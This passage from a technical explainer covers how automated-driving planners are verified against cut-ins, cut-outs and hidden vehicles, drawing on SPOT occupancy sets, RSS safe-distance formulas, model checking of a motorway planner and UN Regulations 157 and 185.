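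How SPOT enlarges a driver's occupancy set after a violation depends on which assumption the driver has broken.

| Measured behaviour | Change to that driver's occupancy set |
|---|---|
| Exceeds the assumed speed cap | The cap rises above the measured speed |
| Accelerates harder than the assumed engine allows | The engine limit disappears |
| Drives backwards | The set includes reversing |
| Enters a lane for the opposite direction | The set includes neighbouring lanes in either direction |

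Althoff and Dolan had already shown how such a change can work. Their test car used the oncoming lane to drive around an obstacle at 7.5 m/s. The obstacle and the other traffic were virtual, so a mistake could not cause a real crash. The manoeuvre passed verification when the nearest oncoming car was 110 to 120 metres away. It failed when that car was 85 to 95 metres away, and the test car had to stop behind the obstacle. In another version, the manoeuvre passed at first, but after 5.9 seconds the oncoming car left its side of the road. The program then stopped assuming that the oncoming car would keep to its lane, and a new check showed that the test car could brake to a standstill before the other car could reach it.

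That correction came in time because the oncoming car was still some distance away. A close cut-in leaves much less room. SPOT excludes merges inside the protected distance until a driver actually begins one, and only then adds the car's possible positions in its new lane to the predicted set. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 25 m/s, so the protected distance is 7.5 metres. The other driver cuts in 5 metres ahead and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². The ego vehicle brakes just as hard 0.3 seconds later, but by then it is travelling 2.4 m/s faster than the car in front, and it hits that car about two seconds later. SPOT accounts for the merge correctly, but too late for braking to prevent the collision. SPOT's developers hold the other driver solely responsible for such a collision if the ego vehicle cannot find a way to avoid it.

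Koschi and Althoff measured how often their assumptions fail on real roads. They drove a BMW four times along a 17-kilometre route near Munich and ran their prediction program on board. For motor vehicles, the program had to relax the acceleration limit in 0.03% of its predictions, the ban on reversing in 2.0%, and the rule about staying in permitted lanes in 2.3%. For cyclists, it had to relax the lane rule in 31%. Most of these cases came from measurement errors or gaps in the map rather than bad driving. For instance, if a cycle lane is missing from the map, a cyclist riding in it appears to have left the road.

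False alarms of this kind also enlarge the sets. In one scene, the program found no safe plan because the map had no lane for a cyclist beside the ego vehicle, and the software also did not take into account that an oncoming car had to give way. Such scenes were rare, and the drives show that the prediction runs fast enough and usually leaves room for a safe plan. However, the researchers planned the ego vehicle's trajectories after the drives, because the authorities had not yet approved automated driving with the system. The drives therefore do not show how other drivers would have reacted to a car that followed those plans.

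### Vehicles hidden behind the lead vehicle

Relaxing assumptions does not help with a vehicle that the sensors have not detected, such as the stationary car in a cut-out. Koschi and Althoff add phantom vehicles to hidden areas, and the program must treat them as real until the sensors show that the space is empty.

The program first traces the edge of the area in which the sensors can detect everyone. It adds a phantom wherever a lane crosses that edge and traffic from the lane could affect the ego vehicle. A phantom on a crossing road may have any speed up to the assumed maximum, and the program computes its occupancy set as it does for any other car. A phantom ahead in the ego vehicle's own lane stands still, which is the worst case because a lawful driver there can only move further away.

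If the lead vehicle blocks the view, the ego vehicle has to be able to stop for a stationary car just beyond it. In the earlier cut-out example, the ego vehicle needed 64.6 metres to stop from 25 m/s. With a lead vehicle 5 metres long and a phantom directly in front of it, the ego vehicle would have to follow about 60 metres behind. A gap of 12.5 metres was enough when the lead vehicle could only brake at the same rate.

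The 60-metre figure is very cautious because it allows for the lead vehicle swerving when its front bumper is already touching the stopped car, which no driver can do. If the lead vehicle's rear is always at least 20 metres from the stopped car when it clears the lane, a gap of about 45 metres is enough. But this shorter gap depends on a new assumption about how late the driver ahead might swerve.

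Koschi and Althoff tested the phantoms at a simulated city junction, where two cars and a cyclist blocked the view. The program added three moving vehicles, two cyclists and 24 stationary obstacles. In the drives near Munich, the software assumed a rectangular field of view that no vehicle obstructed and placed phantoms at its edges, so the drives did not test what happens when the lead vehicle hides a car.

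### Proofs for any number of cars

A theorem prover can cover other drivers' moves without calculating where each car might be. The proof depends on an invariant, a condition that stays true once it holds. For cars in a single lane, the invariant might be that every car has enough room to stop behind the one ahead. The prover has to show that this condition rules out collisions and that every action the cars' controllers allow preserves it. Each step of the argument involves only a car and its neighbours, so the same proof works for any number of cars.

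In *Adaptive Cruise Control*, Loos, Platzer and Nistor used this approach for cars that coordinate through sensors and radio messages. They proved that any number of cars can share a street without colliding, even when cars join a lane from a slip road or a neighbouring lane. A joining car has to leave a safe gap in front and behind, which preserves the invariant. The proof covers only cars that run the verified controller, so it no longer applies if a human driver squeezes into a smaller gap and breaks the invariant.

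The ego vehicle can at least detect this during the drive. ModelPlex, a method from 2014, derives monitoring programs from the same model that the theorem prover used. Aniculaesei, Arnsberger and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, describe its three monitors:

- The **model monitor** checks whether the observed movements match the model.
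- The **controller monitor** checks whether the software's latest decision is one that the model allows.
- The **prediction monitor** checks whether that decision would remain safe if the real movements differed from the model by up to a set amount.

The prediction monitor is the most useful against other drivers because it checks for problems before a deviation causes harm. It still protects only against deviations within the range the engineers chose to allow.

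Aniculaesei and colleagues built a simpler monitor for a delivery robot in simulation. They used Uppaal to verify that the robot always stops before an approaching obstacle reaches it, assuming a top speed for the obstacle. The robot brakes when its distance to the obstacle falls to the sum of its own braking distance, the distance the obstacle could cover while the robot brakes, and a small buffer. In their example, the robot assumes a top speed of 0.2. The proof holds if obstacles move at up to 0.15, but if one moves at 0.25, the monitor reports a broken assumption and the robot switches to a safe state. As with SPOT, the difficulty is that the monitor has to observe the faster obstacle first, and by then the robot may already be too close to it.

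### Sets learned from data

Some researchers use machine learning to compute sets faster. Fan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, trained a neural network on a million examples from a conventional reachability program. The program took about 10 seconds for each step of the prediction, and the network took about 0.1 seconds. In all 200 test scenes, both produced the same result on whether the plan was safe.

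However, the network's sets do not enclose everything. In the scenes with a single car, they covered 98.6% of the conventional set after one step and 95.1% after five. The missing 5% could include a collision, so passing the check no longer proves that a plan is safe. The gain in speed also depends on which method the network is compared with. Koschi and Althoff's program took about 10 milliseconds on average to predict all the surrounding traffic two seconds ahead, and its sets still enclose every movement that the assumptions allow. It does this with a much simpler model of how a car moves.

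Conformal prediction is a statistical technique for limiting how often a learned set fails to contain what actually happens. Suppose an engineer has a program that forecasts where a car will be in two seconds, and 999 recorded cases that were not used to train it. The engineer measures the distance between the forecast and the actual position in each case, sorts the 999 errors from smallest to largest, and takes the 990th. A circle with that radius around the next forecast will contain the car's actual position with at least 99% probability. In general, for *n* recorded cases and an accepted miss rate *α*, the radius is the error at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

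This works with any forecasting program and needs no assumptions about acceleration or traffic law. The circles can also be much smaller than SPOT's sets, because they leave out movements that drivers rarely make. But the 99% is an average over all cases, so if sudden lane changes make up 1% of the recordings, the circles could miss every one of them and still meet the target.

A 1% miss rate is also high for a car that checks its surroundings five times a second. It would allow 180 misses an hour for each nearby vehicle, though most would be harmless. In their work on interaction, Koschi and Althoff estimate that an automated vehicle needs a crash probability of around 10<sup>−10</sup> over five seconds to be safer than a human driver. Conformal prediction would need about ten billion recorded cases to give a set with a miss rate that low.

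The guarantee also requires that the next case and the recorded ones could have occurred in any order with equal probability. Other drivers' reactions can break this condition. If the recordings come from cars that follow closely and the ego vehicle leaves a longer gap, more drivers will cut in than in the recordings. New recordings with the ego vehicle present would help until engineers change its planner, after which drivers may react differently again. SPOT's acceleration limits do not have this weakness because they hold whatever the driver is reacting to.

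### Model checking a motorway planner

Model checking can also find faults in the planning software itself. In 2024, König, Heinzemann and colleagues reported in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* on a motorway planner that Bosch and Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, were developing to decide when to change lanes. The software changes constantly, so translating it into a model by hand would have been too slow. The team instead wrote a tool that converts the C++ code automatically. They then connected the converted code to a model of traffic and used the model checker nuXmv to look for collisions.

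The traffic model has three lanes in one direction. Once a second, every other car may choose any whole-number acceleration from −8 to 6 m/s². It may also signal a lane change, wait, move across, or give up and return to its old lane, and the time these steps take can vary. The model rules out only moves so aggressive that the ego vehicle could not avoid a crash by staying in its lane and immediately braking at up to 8 m/s². This restriction is similar to SPOT's merging rule but allows no reaction time.

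The search found two faults, both involving lane changes. In the first collision, the ego vehicle was following a car that began to move out of the lane while another car further ahead braked hard. The planner's data included only the nearest car in each lane, although the ego vehicle's sensors could have detected the braking car. As the car in front pulled away, the planner treated the road as clearing and accelerated into the braking car. König and colleagues point out that tracking two or three cars ahead would not fully solve the problem, because a whole row of cars could leave the lane in front of a stationary one. The ego vehicle has to keep enough distance for that case.

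The other collision happened when two cars entered the same lane. The ego vehicle decided to move to the empty middle lane and signalled for two seconds before moving. Meanwhile, a car from the far lane moved into the same space. The planner monitored only the neighbouring lane and did not reconsider its decision in time. König and colleagues suggest also monitoring cars that are between the far lane and the middle one, or making it easier to cancel a lane change.

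The team replayed both collisions in a simulator with the complete driving software, and both happened again. The faults were therefore real and not side effects of the simplified model. Ordinary testing could also have found them, but König and colleagues expect it would have taken considerably more effort.

Searching for faults takes much less time than proving that none exist. When nuXmv checked only drives up to a limited length, it found a collision within about two minutes with up to four other cars, and in about 20 minutes with ten. A proof requires a search with no limit on length, which took 30 seconds with one other car but 5.7 days with four. Some of these searches ran for weeks, and the team stopped them before they finished.

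König and colleagues also wrote a small substitute planner of about 100 lines, because they could not publish the original code. The substitute had the same two faults, and after they repaired it, nuXmv proved that it never causes a collision in the traffic model. They say it is unclear what such a proof means for a real car. The model assumes perfect sensors and perfect control of the vehicle, and other cars can change their acceleration only once a second.

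## What gap must a follower keep, and what if another driver takes it away?

SPOT and the traffic model for the Bosch and Cariad planner both leave out the most aggressive cut-ins. To exclude these, engineers need a figure for how close is too close. The best-known figure comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced RSS at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

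RSS starts from five everyday rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. The first two lead to formulas for distance.

### The safe distance, term by term

The safe distance is the smallest gap that prevents a rear car from hitting the front car in its lane in the worst case. In that case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes some time to respond, may be accelerating during that time, and then brakes less hard than the front car.

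Let *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> be the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* the response time, and *a* the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. Let *b* be the braking that the rear car can be sure of achieving, and *B* the front car's hardest braking. The distance has three parts:

- During the response time, the rear car travels *v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*aρ*².
- It is then moving at *v*<sub>r</sub> + *aρ*, and needs another (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *aρ*)² / 2*b* to stop.
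- The front car travels *v*<sub>f</sub>² / 2*B* before it stops, which reduces the gap the rear car needs.

The safe distance is therefore

*d* = *v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / 2*B*,

or zero if this is negative. For two cars at 25 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², assured braking of 5 m/s² and hardest braking of 8 m/s², it is 12.75 + 67.6 − 39.1 = 41.3 metres. The rear car covers that distance in about 1.7 seconds.

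The formula compares only where the cars stop, so the proof must show that they can't touch earlier. Hasuo (2022) works through the cases in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. The front car brakes harder than the rear car (*B* > *b*), so after their speeds become equal, the front car is slower and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

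This argument fails if the rear car brakes harder than the front one. Suppose a car follows a lorry, both at 25 m/s. The lorry brakes at 4 m/s², and the car holds its speed for half a second, then brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of zero because the car can stop in a shorter distance than the lorry. But the car comes one metre closer before its speed falls to the lorry's, so it needs a gap of at least one metre.

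*Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrected a small error in the published derivation that an engineer at a parts supplier had found. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) found further inconsistencies when they wrote the rules out formally in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, and they knew of no automatic verification tool that could handle the rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later reported a proof of the car-following rule, made with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

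Checking the rule on the road also takes little computation. The ego vehicle calculates a limit on its acceleration for each nearby vehicle separately and applies the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the rules so that these limits never conflict on a road where all lanes run in parallel. If the rules also required a front car to speed up when another car approached from behind, the front car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

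### Choosing the numbers

The safe distance depends heavily on the chosen values. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time in the example where both cars travel at 25 m/s.

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 41 m |
| Rear car does not accelerate while responding | 36 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 60 m |
| Assured braking of 4 m/s² | 58 m |
| Assured braking of 7 m/s² | 22 m |
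| Front car's hardest braking of 10 m/s² | 49 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 80 m |

Engineers can measure how well their own vehicle brakes, at least on a given road surface, but the ego vehicle can't measure how hard the car in front can brake. If they set *B* too low, the proof fails when the front car brakes harder than *B*. If they set it very high, the ego vehicle has to leave enough room for every car ahead to stop almost instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would not allow traffic to flow normally. They want regulators to set the values, because each one is an assumption about what other drivers may reasonably do.

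Several groups have tried to derive values from recorded traffic. *eRSS-RAMP* (Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2024) reviews this work, which includes values chosen from recordings of German motorways and a calibration for cut-ins. Another variant uses the rear car's actual acceleration instead of the worst case, which would shorten the distance in the example by about 5 metres when the car is holding its speed. The paper also cites an average response time of 0.83 seconds for automated vehicles in Californian trials, which would raise the distance to 53 metres.

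Hasuo quotes values from a calibration study that used naturalistic driving data (recordings of ordinary drivers on ordinary trips). A response time of 0.3 seconds and assured braking of 4 m/s² give a gap of 50 metres at 25 m/s. The gentler braking adds more distance than the faster response saves.

In a cut-out, the RSS distance is enough only if the lead vehicle leaves the lane while it could still have stopped behind the stationary car, which here means at least 39.1 metres before reaching it. The same is true of any gap based on the lead vehicle's braking. The formula also doesn't cover a lead vehicle that hits the stationary car and stops almost at once.

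### Lateral distance and the proper response

Cars in neighbouring lanes can drive side by side without any gap along the road, so RSS also defines a safe lateral distance. It assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways until they stop drifting. If a car is moving towards the other at lateral speed *u*, it covers

*s*(*u*) = *uρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*u* + *aρ*)² / 2*b*,

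where *a* and *b* are now the lateral acceleration and braking. The safe lateral distance is *s*(*u*<sub>1</sub>) + *s*(*u*<sub>2</sub>) + *μ*. The small margin *μ* is there because no car holds a perfectly straight line.

With an illustrative response time of 0.5 seconds, lateral acceleration of 0.2 m/s², lateral braking of 0.8 m/s² and a margin of 0.1 metres, two cars driving straight ahead need a lateral gap of 0.16 metres. If one drifts towards the other at 1 m/s, they need 1.41 metres. Cars 2 metres wide in the middle of neighbouring 3.5-metre lanes are 1.5 metres apart, so a car changing lanes at this speed is closer than the required 1.41 metres after about a tenth of a second.

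A situation is dangerous only if both distances are unsafe, because two cars must be close in both directions to collide. The proper response, which is the action RSS then requires, depends on which distance became unsafe last. If one car is following another, they are already too close laterally, and the danger begins when the gap along the road becomes too short. The rear car must brake at *b* or harder once the response time is over, and the front car must not brake harder than *B*.

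If the cars are side by side, the danger begins when one moves towards the other. Both must then stop moving sideways towards each other. A car driving straight ahead already complies, so the car changing lanes has to give way.

If the other driver ignores this duty, the fifth rule requires the ego vehicle to look for an evasive manoeuvre, assuming that the other car's acceleration stays constant. The manoeuvre must avoid a collision with that car, end in a situation that is no longer dangerous, and start with an action that meets the ego vehicle's duties towards everyone else.

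### A cut-in at 20 metres

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 25 m/s when a car from the next lane enters 20 metres ahead at 20 m/s. With the same values as before, the safe distance is

12.75 + 67.6 − 25 = 55.35 metres.

The other driver has left little more than a third of that. How hard the ego vehicle has to brake depends on what the other car does next. The table's figures are for an ego vehicle that holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at a constant rate.

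| The other car, after entering | Braking the ego vehicle needs |
|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 0.7 m/s² |
| Brakes at 3.6 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |
| Brakes at 8 m/s² | 9.6 m/s² |

In the first case, the ego vehicle closes 2.5 metres of the gap while responding and has 17.5 metres left to slow by 5 m/s. It must therefore brake at 5² / (2 × 17.5) = 0.7 m/s², which passengers would hardly notice.

In the last case, the other car stops after 25 metres, which gives the ego vehicle 45 metres in all. The ego vehicle travels 12.5 metres while responding and has 32.5 metres left, so it must brake at 25² / (2 × 32.5) = 9.6 m/s². If it can brake at only 8 m/s², it hits the other car 2.3 seconds after the cut-in, with a speed difference of 9 m/s (32 km/h).

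A planner that brakes firmly whenever the gap is under 55 metres will look overcautious, because drivers who change lanes usually keep going. It will also force the traffic behind it to brake. A planner that expects the other car to keep its speed would accept a gap of 5 metres, since the ego vehicle could lose the extra 5 m/s within that distance at its assured braking rate. It will drive smoothly, but it may not be able to avoid a collision if someone cuts in and immediately brakes hard.

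RSS is less strict here than the 55-metre figure suggests. The gap along the road was already unsafe before the other car changed lanes, so the danger began with its sideways movement, and its driver should have stopped moving over. The ego vehicle only has to avoid a collision given what the other car is doing now. If that car stays at 20 m/s, gentle braking is enough. The ego vehicle must also restore a safe gap, which is 29 metres when both cars travel at 20 m/s, so it has to drive more slowly than the other car for a while.

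If the other car brakes at 8 m/s² before the gap has recovered, the vehicles may still collide. Under RSS, the ego vehicle is not responsible for that collision.

### Three kinds of guarantee

A developer could promise that the ego vehicle will never collide with anything, or that it will never be responsible for a collision. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* defines a car as responsible if it failed to follow the rules at some time between the start of the danger and the crash. A third possible promise is passive safety, a robotics term meaning that the ego vehicle is always at a standstill if a collision happens.

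Passive safety and freedom from responsibility are independent. If another driver hits the ego vehicle from behind while it is braking correctly for a queue, the ego vehicle isn't responsible, but it fails passive safety because it is still moving. If it stops for no reason in the middle of a motorway and someone hits it, it satisfies passive safety even though it created the danger. Passive safety suits slow warehouse robots better than cars in fast traffic.

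The main argument for settling for the second guarantee is that the first is impossible, since a car surrounded by traffic can't escape if its neighbours steer into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the only way to avoid such positions is to stay in the car park. They also argue that this limit already exists in law. The duty of care in tort law, the law of compensation for harm, requires drivers to take reasonable care, which can't include preparing for everything that others might physically do.

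The second guarantee also becomes stronger as more road users follow the rules. If everyone followed them and the assumptions about braking held, there would be no collisions. Until then, Hasuo sees a practical benefit for manufacturers, whose liability for accidents is otherwise hard to predict. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* suggests that cars using RSS would be responsible for accidents a thousand times less often than human drivers. That forecast excludes crashes that other road users cause, so the passengers' overall risk of being in a crash remains unknown.

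The first objection is that passengers can be hurt whoever is responsible. The least harmful action may even be one that makes the ego vehicle responsible. Pek, Zahn and Althoff, in *Verifying the Safety of Lane Change Maneuvers of Self-driving Vehicles*, describe such a case at the end of a traffic jam, where the car ahead has slowed to 10 m/s and the car behind is approaching at 30 m/s. If the ego vehicle slows to 10 m/s to keep its distance, the car behind hits it with a speed difference of 20 m/s and is at fault. If the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s, its speed differs from that of either car by only 10 m/s, but it may be responsible for hitting the car ahead. Pek and colleagues recommend allowing the second option, which they say would need a change in the law.

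The guarantee also depends on how demanding the rules are. Roohi and colleagues note that if a policy forbade nothing, no one would ever be at fault, but the policy would prevent no accidents. Under a useful set of rules, at least one party must therefore be at fault in every crash. They add that it is harder to show that rules meet this requirement when sensors have delays, because two cars may then register the start of the danger at different times.

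Breaking a rule is also different from causing a crash. In *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) criticise RSS for not considering causes explicitly. They measure how much one road user's action reduces the collision-free actions open to another, compared with what people would normally expect the first to do. If a driver cuts in and removes 80% of the accelerations and turns that would otherwise have been safe for the ego vehicle, that driver scores 0.8. A score of 1 means no safe action is left. This would distinguish a cut-in that is slightly too close from one that makes a crash unavoidable, whereas RSS treats both as breaches. The measure still needs a definition of normal behaviour, which George and colleagues suggest RSS could supply.

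The front car's duty not to brake harder than *B* can also produce odd results. If *B* is 8 m/s² and the driver brakes at 9 m/s² to avoid a child, making the gap behind unsafe, the driver has broken the rule. Under RSS, the following car can then hit the front car without being responsible. Few people would judge the crash that way, which is a reason to set *B* high, even though this lengthens every gap.

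### Verifying a lane change

Pek and colleagues show what the second guarantee requires when the ego vehicle is the one changing lanes. They translate parts of the Vienna Convention into formulas. For each lane, they calculate a safe space that begins a safe distance ahead of the following vehicle and ends a safe distance behind the leading one. Throughout the lane change, the ego vehicle must be inside the safe space of every lane it occupies, including both lanes while it straddles the marking.

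The leading vehicles may brake fully at any time. The following vehicle in the new lane may accelerate as hard as its engine allows until the ego vehicle has finished changing lanes, because the rules don't state when a driver must react to a merging vehicle. The method assumes that the leading and following vehicles stay in their lanes and that the ego vehicle can detect every relevant vehicle. If a collision happens after a lane change that passed this check, Pek and colleagues conclude that someone else must have broken a rule.

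The gap to the leading vehicle can be shorter if the ego vehicle can steer into the new lane instead of braking. Suppose both vehicles travel at 25 m/s, the lanes are 3.5 metres apart, and the ego vehicle takes 0.3 seconds to start steering and can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s². Changing lanes then takes √(2 × 3.5 / 4) + 0.3 = 1.6 seconds. If the leading vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², the gap shrinks by about 10.5 metres in that time, so a gap of about 10.5 metres is enough. But the new lane must be free throughout the manoeuvre.

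They applied the check to 556 lane changes by human drivers on a motorway in Los Angeles. With a response time of 1 second, which they consider realistic for people, only about 40% were safe. With 0.3 seconds, their value for an automated vehicle, about 55% were safe, and even with no delay only 57% were. Lane changes usually failed the check because the driver left too little room for the vehicle behind them in the new lane, or because that vehicle could have closed the gap by accelerating fully.

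These figures use a safe distance closely related but not identical to the RSS formula. They count lane changes that would be unsafe in the worst case, not near-crashes. When Pek and colleagues added emergency braking in simulation, every lane change that had failed the check ended in a collision, and none that had passed did. The human drivers completed the same manoeuvres on the real road because others rarely brake or accelerate as hard as they can during a lane change. An automated vehicle limited to lane changes that pass the check would have to reject many gaps that people use every day.

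Drivers also follow more closely than the law allows. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) compared recorded traffic with the German rule on following distance and found that drivers violated it by around 10% on average. The rule sets a fixed time gap, so it doesn't account for the difference in speed between the vehicles, which matters a lot in a cut-in.

Pek and colleagues then tested what happens when other vehicles break the assumptions. They generated 100 million random lane changes, of which about 60 million passed the check, and made another vehicle misbehave in each one that passed. About 20 million became unsafe, nearly three quarters of them because a vehicle from a third lane merged into the safe space. The ego vehicle still avoided every collision, and it needed emergency braking in 0.1% of these cases. The misbehaviour was random, so the result doesn't rule out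 a collision if another driver makes the worst possible move.

### The cut-in rule in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) specifies which cut-ins automated lane keeping systems must be able to handle. These systems drive on motorways and similar roads without continuous input from the driver. The first version of the regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h. The limit has been 130 km/h since January 2023, but systems that drive faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes in an emergency. The regulation has been in force since 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it.

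The regulation's general standard resembles the second guarantee. The system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, and it must avoid any other collision if it can do so safely without causing another.

For ordinary following, the regulation sets minimum time gaps that rise from 1 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. At 60 km/h, the minimum gap is 26.7 metres, compared with 22.4 metres under RSS with the values used above. Above 60 km/h, national rules apply. The system must avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and left less than the minimum distance.

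A separate rule covers the cut-in itself. The system must avoid a collision if the other vehicle keeps its speed, has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds, and leaves enough time to collision (TTC). TTC is the gap divided by the difference in speed, *v*<sub>rel</sub>. The system measures it when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking, and the requirement applies if

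TTC > *v*<sub>rel</sub> / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

Multiplying both sides by *v*<sub>rel</sub> turns this into a distance:

gap > *v*<sub>rel</sub>² / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s × *v*<sub>rel</sub>.

The first term is the distance the ego vehicle needs to lose the extra speed when it brakes at 6 m/s². The second is the distance it closes during a delay of 0.35 seconds.

In the worked cut-in, the difference in speed is 5 m/s, so the rule applies to any gap longer than 3.8 metres. At 20 metres, the TTC is 4 seconds, far above the threshold of 0.77 seconds, and the system must avoid the collision. The RSS distance was 55 metres; the UN formula is much less demanding because it assumes that the other vehicle keeps its speed.

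If the other car brakes hard as soon as it is in the lane, the cut-in formula no longer applies, because the car has not kept its speed. The rule for a braking lead vehicle may not apply either, because the car took away the minimum distance. The general duty to avoid preventable collisions remains, but in the regulation the United Nations acknowledges that a system may not fully achieve this outside the listed conditions. The regulation also requires the system to restore its distance without harsh braking unless there is an emergency, so the vehicle remains exposed for some seconds.

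The collision-avoidance rules have no similar formula for cut-outs. The system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates, and must detect the risk from an obstacle that suddenly appears. An annex gives guidance on critical scenarios of this kind.

That guidance uses models of a "competent and careful" driver. If the modelled driver would have avoided a crash, the automated vehicle should avoid it too. Which crashes count as avoidable therefore depends on how the modelled driver reacts. In the original regulation's models, the driver does nothing until recognising a danger and then brakes fully. RSS also divides situations sharply into safe and dangerous. A fuzzy safety model instead uses degrees of danger, so the modelled driver can start to brake gently before the situation becomes critical.

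In the worked cut-in, the ego vehicle had to brake at 9.6 m/s² if the other car braked fully. If it had noticed the other car drifting over and slowed to 23 m/s by the time that car entered the lane, it would have needed 7.9 m/s² with the same 20-metre gap, which is just possible on a dry road. A model in which the follower slows only once the danger is clear would class the crash as unpreventable, while one in which it slows in anticipation could class it as preventable.

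### Rules for driverless vehicles

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as UN Regulation No. 185, which covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles. It will take effect on the date specified in its text for every country in the agreement that hasn't opted out (United Nations, 2026). The forum adopted a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, on the same day (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*).

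The new regulation relies on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must also have a company-wide system for managing safety.

The competent and careful driver remains the standard of comparison, but as a general concept rather than a particular model. A proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose how to apply the concept, explain their choice and combine several approaches, with none presumed better than the others. One manufacturer could therefore use RSS distances and another a driver model, and they could disagree about whether a vehicle should have avoided the same cut-in.

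## What can the planner do when its forecast turns out wrong?

A planner has to rely on a forecast of other traffic, because few long plans are safe against everything other drivers might lawfully do. If it forecasts that a car will stay in the next lane and the car pulls out instead, the ego vehicle needs another manoeuvre that is still possible at that moment. The planner can prepare an emergency manoeuvre in advance, or start with a plan that works for more than one forecast.

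### An emergency manoeuvre prepared in advance

As in the two-horizon scheme described earlier, Pek and Althoff attach a fail-safe trajectory to the first part of an intended trajectory. An ordinary planner has checked the intended trajectory only against the most likely traffic. Their program chooses where to attach the fail-safe trajectory by finding how long the ego vehicle could follow the intended one and still escape from any lawful move by other traffic.

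The time-to-react is the last moment at which an escape is guaranteed. Suppose the ego vehicle is overtaking in the left lane at 25 m/s, and a car 40 metres ahead in the right lane is travelling at 20 m/s. Under the traffic model, that car can pull out at any moment and brake at 8 m/s², stopping after 25 metres. The ego vehicle takes half a second to respond and brakes equally hard, so it stops after 12.5 + 39.1 = 51.6 metres and needs a gap of 51.6 − 25 = 26.6 metres. The gap shrinks by 5 metres a second, so the time-to-react is (40 − 26.6) / 5 = 2.7 seconds.

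Under this traffic model, the ego vehicle never passes the other car. After 2.7 seconds it has to start braking, even if the other car has stayed in its lane, and it ends up behind that car at 20 m/s. SPOT's rule against close merging prevents this.

The escape must also lead to a state that remains safe after the plan ends. Pek and Althoff require the fail-safe trajectory to end in an invariably safe set,

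*S*(*t*) = {*x* : from state *x* at time *t*, the ego vehicle can avoid collisions at every later time}.

*S*(*t*) includes states in which the ego vehicle is standing still in a suitable place or following another vehicle at a safe distance. The time-to-react is the latest time *t* at which the ego vehicle's state *x*(*t*) along the intended trajectory is still in *S*(*t*).

Computing all of *S*(*t*) would take too long during the drive, so the program uses a smaller set of states from which the ego vehicle could brake behind the vehicle ahead or swerve into a neighbouring lane, even if the vehicle ahead braked fully. Leaving out some safe states makes the ego vehicle react earlier than necessary, but including an unsafe one could cause a crash. The smaller set must therefore contain only safe states, even if it omits some. For the same reason, the occupancy sets of other vehicles must be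 overestimates.

Pek and Althoff start the fail-safe trajectory as late as possible, because designers usually want a safety system to intervene only at the last moment. Starting late disrupts less of the intended driving but makes the emergency manoeuvre harsher.

### Why the fallback remains valid

The safety argument is an induction over planning cycles. The ego vehicle starts out stationary. If the program can verify the first plan, the vehicle drives it; otherwise it stays where it is.

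Suppose the ego vehicle is following a verified plan in cycle *k*. If the program verifies a new plan, the vehicle switches to it. If not, the vehicle continues with the old plan, including the fail-safe trajectory at its end. The check on the old plan covered every lawful movement other drivers could make from then on, including any they have made since. Either way, the ego vehicle has a verified plan in cycle *k* + 1, and the same argument applies to the next cycle.

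The fallback also protects against computer faults. Pek and colleagues propose storing the latest fail-safe trajectory in redundant memory, so that the ego vehicle can still follow it if the planning hardware fails.

The induction depends on the assumptions already described about the sensors, the vehicle model and lawful traffic. In particular, drivers behind the ego vehicle in its own lane must keep a safe distance, because the program accounts for followers only in a lane that the ego vehicle is about to enter.

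After a cut-out, the fallback verified in the previous cycle may no longer be safe. In the earlier example with a 25-metre gap, the stationary car came into view about 2 metres too close for the ego vehicle to stop. If the previous check did not include a phantom vehicle there, the old fallback would end in a collision, and the ego vehicle has to find a new manoeuvre with no guarantee that one exists.

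### Braking or swerving

The program tries braking first, because passengers usually prefer it in an emergency. It plans a swerve only if braking cannot prevent the collision.

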